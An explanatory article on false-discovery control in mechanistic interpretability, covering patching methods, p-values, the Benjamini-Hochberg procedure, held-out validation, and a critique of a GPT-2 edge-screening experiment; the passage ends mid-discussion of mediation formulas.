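# Screening candidate causal edges with false-discovery control and validating them on held-out interventions

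## Edges, patching and the control of false discoveries

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. They often draw the network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are directed connections through which one component may influence a later one. Even a small language model has thousands of edges, and most of them probably contribute little to any particular behaviour. To find the edges that contribute more, researchers usually score every candidate with a measure that takes little compute, keep a shortlist, and then intervene on the shortlisted edges more carefully. The first stage, which produces the shortlist, is called a screen.

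Screening can lead to two statistical errors. If a researcher tests enough edges that have no effect, some will look significant by chance. The top-ranked edges will also look stronger than they are, because chance contributed to their high scores. Established statistical methods address both errors, but they rely on assumptions that a network's edges may not meet.

A researcher who calls an edge real may also mean different things. They may mean that the edge has some effect on the output, however small, that its effect is unusually large compared with those of other edges in the same network, or that the network does the task under study noticeably worse without it. Most significance tests check only whether an edge has some effect, but researchers can easily infer the stronger claims from a significant result by mistake.

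### A transformer as a graph

The transformer is the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token position through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which transforms each position separately. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write a layer as two additions to it:

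$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + h^{l}_{\text{attn}}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h^{l}_{\text{ffn}}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Here $x^l$ is the stream on entry to layer $l$, $h^l_{\text{attn}}$ is the summed output of the layer's heads and $h^l_{\text{ffn}}$ is the output of its feed-forward block. (The equations leave out a normalisation step, as interpretability work often does.)

Each component adds its output to the stream without overwriting it, so the input to any component is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier components. This makes an edge well defined. If head $u$ is in an earlier layer than head $v$, then $u$'s output is one term in the sum that $v$ receives, and the edge $u \to v$ is that term considered only as input to $v$. The same output also feeds every other later component, and each of those connections is a separate edge.

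GPT-2 small, an old model that interpretability researchers still experiment on, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Pairing each head with every head in a later layer gives 9,504 candidate edges. Graphs with finer-grained nodes have many more. Many researchers work with features, which are directions in activation space found by a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder. With 32 features for each of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a layer has 24,576 features, which gives about 604 million pairs between one layer and the next.

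### Patching a component and patching an edge

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another prompt and measures the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. The first run uses a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the clean run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

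To put a number on this, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference (LD). A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities, and here the LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised patch effect is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the LD is 4 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one, and 0.5 after the patch. The effect is 3.5/7, so the patch restored half of the lost preference for Paris.

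Copying clean activations into a corrupted run is called denoising, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run is called noising. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that denoising reveals which activations are enough to restore a behaviour, while noising reveals which ones the behaviour needs. Suppose a component fires only if A and B both supply the right signal. Noising A breaks it, but denoising A alone does nothing, since B is still corrupt. If either signal is enough, denoising A restores the component, but noising A alone has no visible effect. Similarly, some attention heads act as backups that take over when a researcher disables the usual head, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the loss. A small measured effect is therefore poor evidence that a component plays no part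 in the behaviour.

Patching a whole component changes what every later component reads. Path patching narrows the intervention to a single route. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, gave it a general form: they expand the network's graph so that each consumer of an output has its own copy, and then feed the corrupted prompt to the chosen copies only. For one edge the recipe is simple, because the receiver's input is a sum. *Observable Propagation* (2023) sets it out in roughly this way. Let $x_i$ be the clean prompt in pair $i$ and $x_i'$ the corrupted one, let $a_u$ be the sender's output and $z_v$ the receiver's input. The researcher swaps one term,

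$$z_v^{\text{patched}} = z_v(x_i) - a_u(x_i) + a_u(x_i'),$$

lets the receiver and everything after it recompute, and records the change. The effect for that pair, and the mean over $n$ pairs, are

$$e_i = LD(x_i) - LD(x_i;\, u \to v \text{ patched}), \qquad \bar{e} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

A positive $e_i$ means that the edge was helping the right answer.

Path patching can distinguish structures that component patching cannot. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two such structures. In the first, head A influences the output C only through B. In the second, A influences C directly, while B reads from A and adjusts the strength of the signal. Patching A changes C in both cases, but patching the direct edge from A to C has an effect only in the second. Paired patching, the subject of the next section, addresses the same distinction by patching two components separately and together.

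Some evidence also suggests that component patching alone misses parts of a circuit. Zhang and Nanda applied it to indirect object identification, a task in which a model must complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had mapped the heads responsible in GPT-2 small, including three "name mover" heads that copy the answer to the end of the sentence. Using 500 prompts and measuring the logit difference, Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three. They concluded that recovering the full circuit required path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

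Their detection rule counted a head if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads, which is not a significance test. If the effects of GPT-2 small's 144 heads followed a bell curve, such a rule would pick out six or seven of them whatever the heads were doing. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) keeps an edge when patching it pushes task performance below a fixed threshold. Both rules select by effect size, and neither comes with an estimate of how often it would pass an edge that does nothing, which a p-value would provide.

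### From patch effects to a p-value

A significance test is used to decide whether the data justify rejecting a statement called the null hypothesis. For an edge, the natural null hypothesis is that the average effect over all prompts of the kind under study is zero. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis were true.

The null hypothesis of zero average effect makes sense only if the effects keep their signs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues mostly average a dissimilarity that cannot be negative, such as the absolute change in loss, so that an edge's helpful effects on some prompts don't cancel out its harmful effects on others. This is reasonable for judging how well an explanation fits, but the average is above zero for any edge that changes anything, so a test for a zero average would reject the null for every such edge.

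Suppose patching one edge on eight prompt pairs gives effects of 0.30, 0.12, 0.25, −0.05, 0.18, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.10, with a mean of 0.15. There are three common ways to turn these numbers into a p-value.

The paired t-test divides the mean effect by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the effects divided by $\sqrt{n}$. It is paired because each effect is the difference between two runs on the same prompt. The standard error is 0.039, so $t = 3.8$, and with eight prompts the two-sided p-value is about 0.007. The test assumes that the mean is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable with hundreds of prompts but doubtful with eight.

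The sign test ignores the sizes of the effects and counts only their directions. Seven of the eight effects are positive. If positive and negative signs were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would have probability 18/256, so p is about 0.07. Strictly, this tests whether positive and negative effects are equally common, which is a slightly different null hypothesis.

A permutation test keeps the sizes of the effects and flips their signs. If the effects are symmetric around zero under the null, all 256 patterns of signs are equally likely. Four of them give a total at least as far from zero as the observed one, so p is 4/256, or about 0.016. With more prompts, there are too many patterns to list, so researchers draw a random sample of $B$ of them and count the observed pattern as one more draw. The smallest possible p-value is then $1/(B+1)$, which matters a lot when there are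 thousands of tests.

So the same eight effects can be significant at 0.05 under one test but not another. A researcher should choose the test before seeing the results. Using more prompts also helps, because with only eight, the sign-flipping p-value cannot fall below 2/256, even if all eight effects are positive.

All three tests treat the eight effects as separate pieces of evidence, so the unit of observation has to be the prompt rather than the token position. A researcher who patches an edge at 20 positions in each of 50 prompts has 1,000 numbers, but positions within a prompt share its words, topic and answer. If effects within a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean is 10.5 times what the formula for 1,000 independent values gives. The true standard error is then more than three times the reported one, and a reported $t$ of 3 should be below 1. Averaging the effects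 within each prompt before testing avoids this error. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a comparison of prompting styles for code generation, similarly averages the differences across personas and targets to one number per query, then runs a signed-rank test (a relative of the sign test that also uses the ranks of the sizes) on the 304 queries. Brain-imaging researchers do the same with people, as in an example in *The stable false discovery rate* (Ramdas, 2026) where each volunteer contributes one value per location in the brain.

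A small p-value is little evidence that an edge has a large effect. Nearly every component in a transformer can influence nearly every later one through the residual stream, so an average effect of exactly zero is probably rare. An edge with a mean effect of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1 across prompts has an expected $t$ of 0.1 with 100 prompts, but above 3 with 100,000. With enough prompts, a researcher could therefore reject the null for most of the graph. To claim that an edge's effect is unusually large, one needs a different null, such as one fitted to the bulk of the observed scores (an empirical null, which comes up again with edges selected from GPT-2's weights).

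The claim that an edge matters for a behaviour needs a different kind of number, because a p-value for a single edge doesn't measure how much of the behaviour a proposed set of paths explains. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure the share of a behaviour that survives when they corrupt every path outside such a set. They studied induction, the tendency of a model to repeat a continuation it has already seen in the text, in a small two-layer transformer. Separate hypotheses about the three inputs of the model's induction heads explained 64%, 49% and 53% of the effect. Together, they explained 28%, leaving out most of the behaviour.

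### Ten thousand tests and a dead salmon

A p-value below 0.05 occurs one time in twenty when the null hypothesis is true. That is tolerable for one edge, but if a researcher tests 10,000 edges and none of them has any effect, the expected number of false positives is 10,000 × 0.05 = 500. Whether the tests are independent affects the spread but not the expected number. Independent tests would give between about 455 and 545 false positives nearly every time, whereas correlated tests might give 50 on one dataset and 2,000 on the next.

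Neuroscientists face the same problem. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) tests directed connections between 80 biological neurons. Testing all 6,320 candidate edges at 0.05 gives about 316 expected false positives. In the best-known demonstration, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis of which small volumes of tissue (voxels) responded. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a lenient level of 0.25.

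That scan used a threshold of 0.001, fifty times stricter than 0.05. With 8,064 independent tests, this threshold would produce about eight false positives on average. The salmon scan produced twice that many, in clumps, plausibly because neighbouring voxels share noise. Many analysts at the time thought a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size were enough protection. In their later journal article of the same title, Bennett and colleagues reported that about a quarter of the relevant studies in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used no correction for multiple comparisons.

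*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the comparison to neural networks. In place of the dead fish, it uses BERT, an early language model, with all its weights randomised so that it cannot have learned anything. The experiment runs 300 film reviews through the model, summarises each layer's activations by their principal components (the directions of greatest variation), and correlates each component with whether the review was positive. Without correction, some of these correlations are significant at the 0.05 level. The paper acknowledges that this is the easy case, since a correction for multiple comparisons should remove these false positives.

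In the harder case, the experiment trains simple classifiers, or probes, to read sentiment from the activations of the trained BERT. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. But probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies also beat guessing, and at no layer was the trained model statistically distinguishable from these copies. Correcting for false discoveries does not help, because probes really can read something about sentiment from a random network. Above-chance accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what BERT learned in training than readers would have assumed.

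Edges have the same weakness, because patching them changes the output even of a randomly initialised transformer. Rejecting the null hypothesis of zero effect for an edge therefore doesn't show that training produced the effect, however strict the correction for multiple testing. To test that, a researcher has to run the same analysis on a randomised network and compare the results.

### The false discovery rate and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

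Bonferroni's correction, the oldest in wide use, divides the significance level by the number of tests $m$, which limits the chance of even one false positive to the chosen level. For 10,000 edges at 0.05, the threshold becomes 0.000005. An edge would need at least 19 prompts with every effect in the same direction to reach this threshold in the sign-flipping test. If the researcher samples the sign patterns at random, the test also needs about 200,000 draws. Most real edges with moderate effects will not reach the threshold.

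Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that this is often the wrong thing to guard against. One of their examples is the screening of chemicals for drug development. There a few false leads do no great harm, because a second, confirmatory phase will catch them, but too large a fraction of false leads would clog that phase. Screening edges is the same kind of problem. So they proposed to limit the proportion of errors instead. Let $R$ be the number of null hypotheses a procedure rejects, and $V$ the number it rejects wrongly. The false discovery rate (FDR) is

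$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{R}\right], \quad \text{with } V/R \text{ taken as } 0 \text{ when } R = 0$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) keeps the false discovery rate at or below a chosen level $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$, finds the largest rank $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le kq/m$, and rejects the null hypotheses at ranks 1 to $k$.

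Suppose a researcher tests ten candidate edges at $q = 0.05$. Five p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.017, 0.019 and 0.024, and the other five are above 0.05. The table compares BH with Bonferroni and with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY), which is stricter than BH.

| Rank | p-value | BH threshold | Bonferroni threshold | BY threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
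| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.0085 |
| Edges kept | | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The third edge misses its own BH threshold, 0.017 against 0.015, but BH keeps it because the procedure looks for the largest rank that passes, and the fifth does. Benjamini and Hochberg describe the procedure in another way that helps explain this. If a researcher rejects every null hypothesis with a p-value up to some cutoff $a$, the expected number of false positives is at most $am$, and dividing that by the number of rejections gives a rough upper estimate of the false share. At a cutoff of 0.017, that is 0.17 false positives among three edges, or 5.7%, which is too high. At 0.024, it is 0.24 among five, or 4.8%, which is acceptable. BH picks the cutoff that yields the longest list with an estimated share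 of at most $q$, so it keeps all five edges, including the third.

Software often gives this result in the form of adjusted p-values, which a reader can compare directly with $q$. The adjusted value at rank $i$ is the smallest of $m p_{(j)}/j$ over all ranks $j \ge i$, capped at 1. For the five edges, the adjusted values are 0.010, 0.020, 0.0475, 0.0475 and 0.048.

For $m$ tests, BY is BH with $q$ divided by the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$ (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001, *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*). For ten tests the sum is 2.93, so BY at 0.05 is BH at about 0.017, and only the first edge passes. For 10,000 tests the sum is 9.8.

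This extra strictness makes the guarantee hold however the tests depend on each other. All three procedures need valid p-values, meaning that a true null yields a p-value below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Bonferroni needs nothing more. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it to a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a high test statistic for one true null never makes high statistics elsewhere less likely. One-sided tests on normal data with no negative correlations meet this condition.

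It is doubtful that a typical screen of edges meets that condition. Edges with a common sender, tested on the same prompts, have correlated effects, and where one path compensates for another the correlation may well be negative. Many screens also use two-sided tests, since an edge can help or hurt. None of this shows that BH fails on edges. It does mean that nobody can quote the theorem as a guarantee without a further argument. The study of 80 neurons chose BY for this reason, at a level of 0.10, which for 6,320 edges amounts to BH at about 0.011. (E-values and knockoffs, newer tools that address dependence in other ways, come later.)

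Even where the conditions hold, the FDR is an average over repetitions of the whole experiment, so controlling it does not limit the proportion of false edges in any particular list. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that no procedure could guarantee such a limit, because if no edge has any effect, a list with even one edge is 100% false. In that case, under independence, BH with $q = 0.05$ returns an empty list 95% of the time and an entirely false one 5% of the time, for an average of 5%. Someone with a non-empty list cannot tell from the procedure alone whether any edge has an effect.

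The list of discoveries can also change a lot with analysis choices that all seem defensible. Ramdas reanalysed a classic dataset of 7,129 gene-expression measurements in 38 leukemia patients, running BH at 0.10 in 120 versions that differed in the treatment of weak measurements, the test statistic and the number of patients kept. The versions produced between 178 and 951 discoveries, and only 66 measurements appeared on every list.

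Interpretability researchers have begun to use BH routinely, although often on families of tests much smaller than a screen. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies it to 18 intervention tests, covering three methods on each of six models. After correction, 14 have adjusted p-values below 0.05, including all six activation-patching tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses BH throughout its study of circuit discovery, and 38 of 160 tests are significant in one group of analyses. Both papers test conclusions about circuits or groups of heads after the candidates have been chosen. A correction over 18 final tests cannot account for an earlier search through thousands of heads or edges on the same prompts.

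### The winner's curse

Suppose a researcher scores 1,000 edges, none of which has any effect, and each score is a mean over prompts with a standard error of 0.1. Most scores fall between −0.2 and 0.2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top edge scores near 0.32. It gets this score only through noise in the first batch of prompts, an effect called the winner's curse, and its expected score on fresh prompts is zero.

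Selection also inflates the scores of edges with real effects. Suppose an edge has a true effect of 0.2 and the same standard error, and the screen keeps only scores above 0.3. The edge passes about one time in six. Its score averages 0.35 when it passes, but 0.2 on fresh prompts, so a researcher who reports the screening score overstates the effect by three quarters on average.

Correcting for multiple tests does not fix this. In their journal article, Bennett and colleagues distinguish false positives among the selected voxels from the inflation of estimates for voxels selected by the same measure. BH affects which edges are selected, but their estimated effect sizes stay inflated, most of all when the threshold is strict and the measurements are noisy. More prompts reduce the inflation but do not remove it. Four times as many halve the standard error and bring the top null score in the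 example down to 0.16.

### Selecting on one split and testing on another

The standard remedy, which statisticians call screen-and-clean, has two stages. Before looking at any results, the researcher divides the prompts into a discovery split and an evaluation split. They score all candidate edges on the discovery split and keep a shortlist. They then test only the shortlisted edges on the evaluation split, correcting for the number of edges on the shortlist instead of the full number of candidates. If 50 edges out of 10,000 make the shortlist, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/50 = 0.001.

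Correcting for only 50 tests is valid because the evaluation prompts played no part in choosing those 50 edges. A null edge on the shortlist has the same 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05 on fresh prompts as any other null edge, however the researcher chose the shortlist. If the researcher selects and tests edges on the same prompts, this correction no longer controls false discoveries. Among 10,000 null edges with independent tests, for example, the 50 smallest p-values all lie below about 0.005. If the researcher ran BH on only those 50 at $q = 0.05$, the largest p-value would fall well below its threshold of 0.05, so BH would keep all 50 false edges.

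The split also allows much more freedom in choosing the discovery score, which need not be a valid p-value, or even a p-value. It can be a gradient-based approximation, a quantity computed from the weights, or a researcher's judgement from inspecting heatmaps. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly distinguish exploratory patching, which generates hypotheses, from confirmatory patching, which checks them. According to the same article on the salmon, a researcher may use a looser threshold to pick a region when a separate half of the data will test it.

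Splitting the prompts reduces power, the chance of detecting a real edge. Each half has fewer prompts, so standard errors grow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and a real edge must pass both screening and validation. Suppose an edge's true effect is five standard errors when the researcher uses every prompt. A test on the full data, with a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 tests, would detect it about 67% of the time. After an even split, the effect is only 3.5 standard errors in each half. The edge makes a top-50 shortlist about 77% of the time and then passes the test at 0.001 about 60% of the time, so even with the less strict correction, the split procedure detects it only 46% of the time overall.

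Splitting is often a poor choice if the only aim is to detect as many edges as possible from a fixed set of prompts. But it gives an estimate of the effect that selection has not inflated, which no correction on the full data provides. It also suits language models, for which computation is often scarcer than prompts. Patching 10,000 edges on 400 prompts each takes four million patched runs, while patching the 50 edges that survive screening on 200 prompts each takes 10,000. Where new prompts are easy to generate, a researcher can recover the lost power by making the evaluation split larger.

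A failure on the evaluation split needs careful interpretation for the same reason. Ramdas checked the leukemia findings against a separate group of 34 patients. Of the measurements that the 120 analyses had selected most persistently, 51% were significant again in the same direction, compared with 5.5% of the least persistent ones. The gap suggests that more persistent findings are more likely to be real. But Ramdas does not treat the unconfirmed half as false, because a group that small would miss many true differences.

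All of this assumes that the evaluation prompts are fresh, and with language models they often are not. Researchers commonly generate prompts by filling names and objects into a few templates, so a random split puts the same templates, and often the same names, on both sides. An edge that responds to a peculiarity of one template, such as a particular verb, will respond to it again on the evaluation split, and the result will look like a replication.

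The earlier example shows how much this can matter. It had 1,000 edges with no average effect, and 100 discovery prompts that gave a standard error of 0.1. Suppose the prompts come from ten templates, and each edge's effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a mean of zero over all possible templates. The top edge now scores about 0.45 on the discovery split. On new prompts from the same ten templates, its expected score falls only to about 0.21, because the part of its score due to chance effects of those templates carries over. With 400 such prompts in the evaluation split, the standard error would be 0.05 and the edge's expected score would be four standard errors from zero, even though its expected score on new templates is zero.

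Splitting by template, and by name where names could matter, fixes this by ensuring that nothing on the evaluation side has appeared on the discovery side. The analysis also has to account for the grouping. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) does this in a different setting. Its bootstrap (a way of estimating uncertainty by redrawing the data at random) draws whole datasets first, then the repeated runs within them. The equivalent for patching is to redraw templates first, then prompts within them. With ten templates, the researcher has something closer to ten observations than to several hundred, and can get more only by writing more templates.

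## Screened edges in GPT-2 re-tested by paired patching

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, combine all of these steps in one experiment on GPT-2 small. They scored candidate edges with a cheap measure on half of their prompts, patched the selected edges on the other half, and applied BH to the results. The experiment fills a single table in an appendix. Most of the paper is about whether graphs built from patching results can tell one kind of corrupted prompt from another. (A graph kernel is a measure of similarity between two graphs, which a classifier can use.)

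In the better controlled of the researchers' two main comparisons, the graph classifier was right every time, but so was a classifier given the raw patch effects and no graph. The graph classifier also did equally well when the researchers dropped the rule that edges must point forwards. High accuracy is therefore little evidence that an edge in these graphs transmits anything from one node to another. The researchers had to intervene on pairs of nodes to test whether it does.

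### The task and the grid of nodes

The task is again indirect object identification (IOI), the choice between two names. In Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri's example, "Alice gave Bob a book. Bob thanked", the natural completion is "Alice", the name that has appeared only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues named the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and generated sentences for it from 15 templates. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56.

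They corrupt these prompts in three ways: name_swap replaces one name with a distractor, abba exchanges the two names, and second_subject_swap changes the subject of the second sentence. In the example, abba would give roughly "Bob gave Alice a book. Alice thanked", and second_subject_swap would give "Alice gave Bob a book. Alice thanked". The paper calls each combination of a task and a corruption a slice.

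The choice of slices matters because the prompt text alone can reveal which corruption was applied. A classifier given only surface features of the prompts could distinguish name_swap from abba perfectly. The edge experiment uses a balanced pair, abba and second_subject_swap, whose prompts both contain the target name twice and the other name once. On this pair, the surface classifier was right only 55% of the time, close to chance.

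Each node is the full residual stream vector of 768 numbers at one layer and one token, so 12 layers and 10 tokens give 120 nodes. An edge here is broader than the single added term of the previous section, because it covers every route by which the first vector could affect the second. When both nodes are at the same token, one of those routes is the residual stream itself, so a change at layer 3 will normally still be there at layer 6, whatever the attention heads do in between.

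For each node $u$ and prompt pair $i$, the researchers restored the clean activation in the corrupted run and measured the change in the output:

$$E_u^{(i)} = O(x_i^{\text{crp}};\ u \text{ restored}) - O(x_i^{\text{crp}})$$

This is denoising, and $O$ is the logit of the correct name rather than the difference between the two names' logits. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a plain logit also rises when a patch raises many logits at once. Some of the measured restoration may therefore be unrelated to choosing between Alice and Bob.

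### Two cheap weights and an expensive one

The paper defines three weights for an edge from $u$ to $v$. Co-influence (CI) is the correlation between the two nodes' patch effects across prompts:

$$w^{\text{CI}}(u \to v) = \text{corr}\big(E_u^{(i)},\, E_v^{(i)}\big)$$

The correlation between the effects of $u$ and $v$ is high when restoring $u$ helps most on the same prompts where restoring $v$ helps most. Computing it requires only the single-node effects, which take 120 patched runs per prompt. But two nodes can correlate without influencing each other. The gap between the clean and corrupted logits is probably larger for some pairs of names, and on those prompts every useful node will have a larger effect. Correlation also has no direction, so edges are directed by convention from the node in the earlier layer to the node in the later one, or from the earlier token to the later one if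 the nodes share a layer.

Partial correlation (PC) is meant to remove such shared causes. It is the correlation that remains between $u$ and $v$ after a linear adjustment for the effects of all the other nodes:

$$w^{\text{PC}}(u \to v) = \frac{-\,(\Sigma^{-1})_{uv}}{\sqrt{(\Sigma^{-1})_{uu}\,(\Sigma^{-1})_{vv}}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the patch effects. PC needs no further runs of the model, only the inversion of a 120 × 120 matrix, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. But a covariance matrix for 120 nodes has no inverse when estimated from 50 or even 100 prompts, so the researchers add a ridge penalty (a constant on the diagonal). The size of the penalty partly determines which edges rank highest. PC also adjusts for nodes that lie between $u$ and $v$, so it will tend to rank near neighbours above pairs connected through intermediaries.

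The weight they would most like to have is direct influence (DI), which comes from paired patching. They restore $u$ alone, then restore $u$ and $v$ together, and subtract:

$$w^{\text{DI}}(u \to v) = \mathbb{E}_i\big[E_{u,v}^{(i)} - E_u^{(i)}\big]$$

DI requires a separate patched run for every pair of nodes. The 120 nodes form 7,140 pairs, so 50 prompts would take 357,000 paired runs, compared with 6,000 single-node runs for CI. Testing 200 selected edges on 50 prompts takes 10,000 paired runs. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri consider the full computation feasible for GPT-2 small, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. Adding a node for the attention output and one for the MLP output at each position would raise it to 64,620. They therefore use CI and PC to select candidate edges and test only those with paired patching.

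### The two validation tests

The researchers first tested ten candidate edges on ten prompt pairs. All ten edges passed BH at 0.05, and the strongest were at the last token in layers 9 to 11.

That all ten edges pass BH is weaker evidence than it may sound, because BH keeps every edge on a list exactly when the largest p-value is at or below $q$. Here, that only requires all ten uncorrected p-values to be at most 0.05. The paper also doesn't state whether the ten prompt pairs were separate from the prompts that suggested the edges, or which of its scores the test used.

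For the main test, the researchers generated 100 examples per slice and split them into a discovery pool and a held-out evaluation pool of 50 each. On the discovery pool, they chose four groups of 50 edges: those with the highest CI, those with the highest PC, a random group, and a group with low CI. They then applied paired patching to all 200 edges on the evaluation pool.

| Group of edges | Edges | Activation influence, $I$ | Pass BH on $I$ | Mediation, $M$ | Necessity |
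|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top CI | 50 | 0.373 ± 0.059 | 50 | 0.018 ± 0.027 | 0.068 ± 0.146 |
| Top PC | 50 | 0.305 ± 0.187 | 45 | 0.053 ± 0.178 | −0.213 ± 0.375 |
| Random | 50 | 0.122 ± 0.253 | 29 | 0.073 ± 0.716 | 0.052 ± 0.303 |
| Low-ranked CI | 50 | 0.102 ± 0.153 | 33 | 0.112 ± 0.454 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |

The values are means and standard deviations, apparently across the edges in each group. Activation influence measures how strongly restoring $u$ changes the activation at $v$, while mediation and necessity concern the output. The paper does not give a formula for influence or necessity, name the test behind the p-values, or state whether BH was applied to each group separately or to all 200 edges together.

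The first numerical column is the best evidence for the screen. Edges with high CI have about three times the average influence of random edges. The difference of 0.251 is nearly seven standard errors when the 50 edges in each group are treated as independent. The edges share nodes and prompts, so the true uncertainty is larger, but a gap this large is unlikely to be noise. A low-compute correlation on one set of prompts found pairs of nodes with above-average influence on another set.

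The counts of edges that pass BH are harder to interpret. More than half of the random edges pass, and low-ranked edges pass slightly more often than random ones.

### Why 29 random edges pass

Nearly all of the 29 random edges probably have some influence on their destinations. If BH holds the false discovery rate at 5%, a list of 29 edges would contain one or two false positives on average.

This is less surprising given how the grid works. Information in GPT-2 moves from earlier layers to later ones, and attention carries it only to the same token or a later one. The paper does not count the pairs that satisfy both conditions, but there are 66 ways to choose an earlier and a later layer from 12, and 55 ways to choose a source token and a destination token at or after it from 10. This gives 66 × 55 = 3,630 pairs, or 51% of the 7,140 that the paper's ordering rule admits. Of the rest, 2,970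 have the destination in a later layer but at an earlier token, and 540 have both nodes in the same layer. In these remaining pairs, $u$ cannot influence $v$.

If the researchers drew their random edges evenly from all 7,140 pairs, about 25 of the 50 would therefore be able to pass. A draw would contain 29 or more such pairs about one time in five, so the observed count is reasonably consistent with this explanation, which implies that nearly every random pair that could show influence did. The exact number of tokens hardly matters. Some of the paper's heatmaps have 11 positions, and the share of pairs able to pass is then 50.4%.

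But that depends on how the researchers drew the random group, which the paper does not state. They may have excluded impossible pairs first, in which case 58% of the possible ones passed. They may also have drawn from the edges left after a sparsification step, which keeps the five strongest outgoing edges of each node. And 3,630 is an upper limit, because if a corruption changes only one word, every position before that word has identical activations in the clean and corrupted runs, and restoring them changes nothing. The count of 25 shows that chance could produce a pass rate near one half, but not that it produced the 29.

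On any of these accounts, the test was so easy to pass that it could not distinguish the screened edges from ordinary ones. Its null hypothesis is that $u$ has no influence on $v$. This is almost certainly false whenever there is an open route between the two positions, and 50 prompts are often enough to reject it. When $u$ and $v$ are at the same token, it is false by construction, because the residual stream carries $u$'s vector forward.

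The impossible pairs also inflate the difference in means. If the 21 random edges that failed have an average influence of zero, the 29 that passed average about 0.21, and the advantage of the top CI edges shrinks from a factor of 3.1 to a factor of 1.8. Some of the remaining advantage may come from the kind of edge that CI selects. Neighbouring layers at the same token hold nearly the same vector, so their patch effects should rise and fall together, and CI will rank such pairs highly. Only 660 of the 7,140 pairs are at the same token, so a random group of 50 would contain about five. The paper doesn't list the edges in its table, so readers cannot check how much of the difference this explains. A comparison with random pairs that have the same distance in layers and tokens would show how much.

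The same problem occurs when researchers score edges from a model's weights. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that 47% of GPT-2's head pairs were significant against a theoretical null, so it used an empirical null to select edges.

### Influence on a node and mediation of the output

The influence score measures only the effect on $v$, not whether $v$ passes anything on to the answer. The results for that second step are much weaker. The top CI edges have the strongest influence but the lowest mean mediation score of the four groups, at 0.018. The random edges average 0.073, which is compatible with zero because the standard deviation of 0.716 gives a standard error of about 0.10. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri describe mediation and necessity as more variable than influence, and they limit their conclusion to causal activity at the selected locations.

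Part of the explanation is in the formulas. The table defines mediation as

$$M = R(\{u,v\}) - R(\{v\}),$$

where $R$ is the recovery of the output after restoring the nodes in brackets. The paper gives no formula for $R$. The usual one, as in *Test, then Route* (2026), is the share of the gap between the two unpatched runs that the patch closes. DI subtracts the effect of $u$ from the joint effect, whereas $M$ subtracts the effect of $v$. So DI measures what restoring $v$ adds once $u$ is clean, and $M$ measures what restoring $u$ adds once $v$ is clean.

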